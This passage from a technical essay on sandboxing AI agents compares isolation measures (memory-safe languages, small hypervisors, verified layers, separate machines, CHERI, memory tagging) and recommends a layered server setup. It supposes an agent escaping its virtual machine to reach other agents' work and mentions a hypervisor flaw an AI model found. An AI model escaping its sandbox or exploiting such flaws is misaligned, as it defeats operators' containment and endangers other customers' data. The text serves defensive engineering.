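As a compromise, operators can share each machine only among agents that belong to the same customer or have the same level of access. An agent that escapes its virtual machine can then reach other agents' work but not other customers' data. This wastes some capacity when a customer has few agents, but it is still much cheaper than giving each agent a whole server.

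### Combinations that cover each other's gaps

| Measure | What the operator can stop trusting | What the operator still has to trust | What could cover the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe language | Most of the rewritten code not to have memory errors | Passages marked unsafe, and any C underneath | CHERI or memory tags |
| Small hypervisor | Most device emulation | The host kernel | A verified isolation layer, or tags in the kernel |
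| Verified layer | The proved code not to contain mistakes | The hardware, and services outside the proof | Memory-safe hardware for those services |
| Separate machines | Everything the agents would otherwise share | The network, firmware and shared services | Safe languages and CHERI in the services |
| CHERI | Protected code not to make out-of-bounds accesses | The logic of the software, and its choice of bounds | Proofs of the code that sets the bounds |

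Memory-safe hardware complements safe languages especially well because it also checks the code that the compiler cannot. In the hypervisor flaw that Mythos Preview found, a capability covering only the guest's own memory would have stopped the write. Tags would probably have stopped it too, if the hypervisor had tagged its own memory differently from the guest's. With either protection, the guest could still have crashed the program that ran it. Safe languages can already be combined with tagging, but developers are still working on Rust support for CHERI.

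Verification and CHERI cover different kinds of mistake. A proof about a small isolation layer can show that the layer grants each guest the right memory, which no bounds check can establish. CHERI can limit the damage from bugs in unverified drivers and device code. Both rely on the processor, so neither helps if a bit flips or a secret leaks through timing, but using separate machines does.

An operator choosing in December 2026 could run each customer's agents on reserved AmpereOne servers, in microVMs with as few devices as possible, and use synchronous memory tagging in the host kernel. All the parts exist, and based on the database study's figures, tagging would probably slow the host code by around 10%. The operator would still have to write the package servers and other gateways in a memory-safe language and keep them small, because every agent on every machine connects to them.
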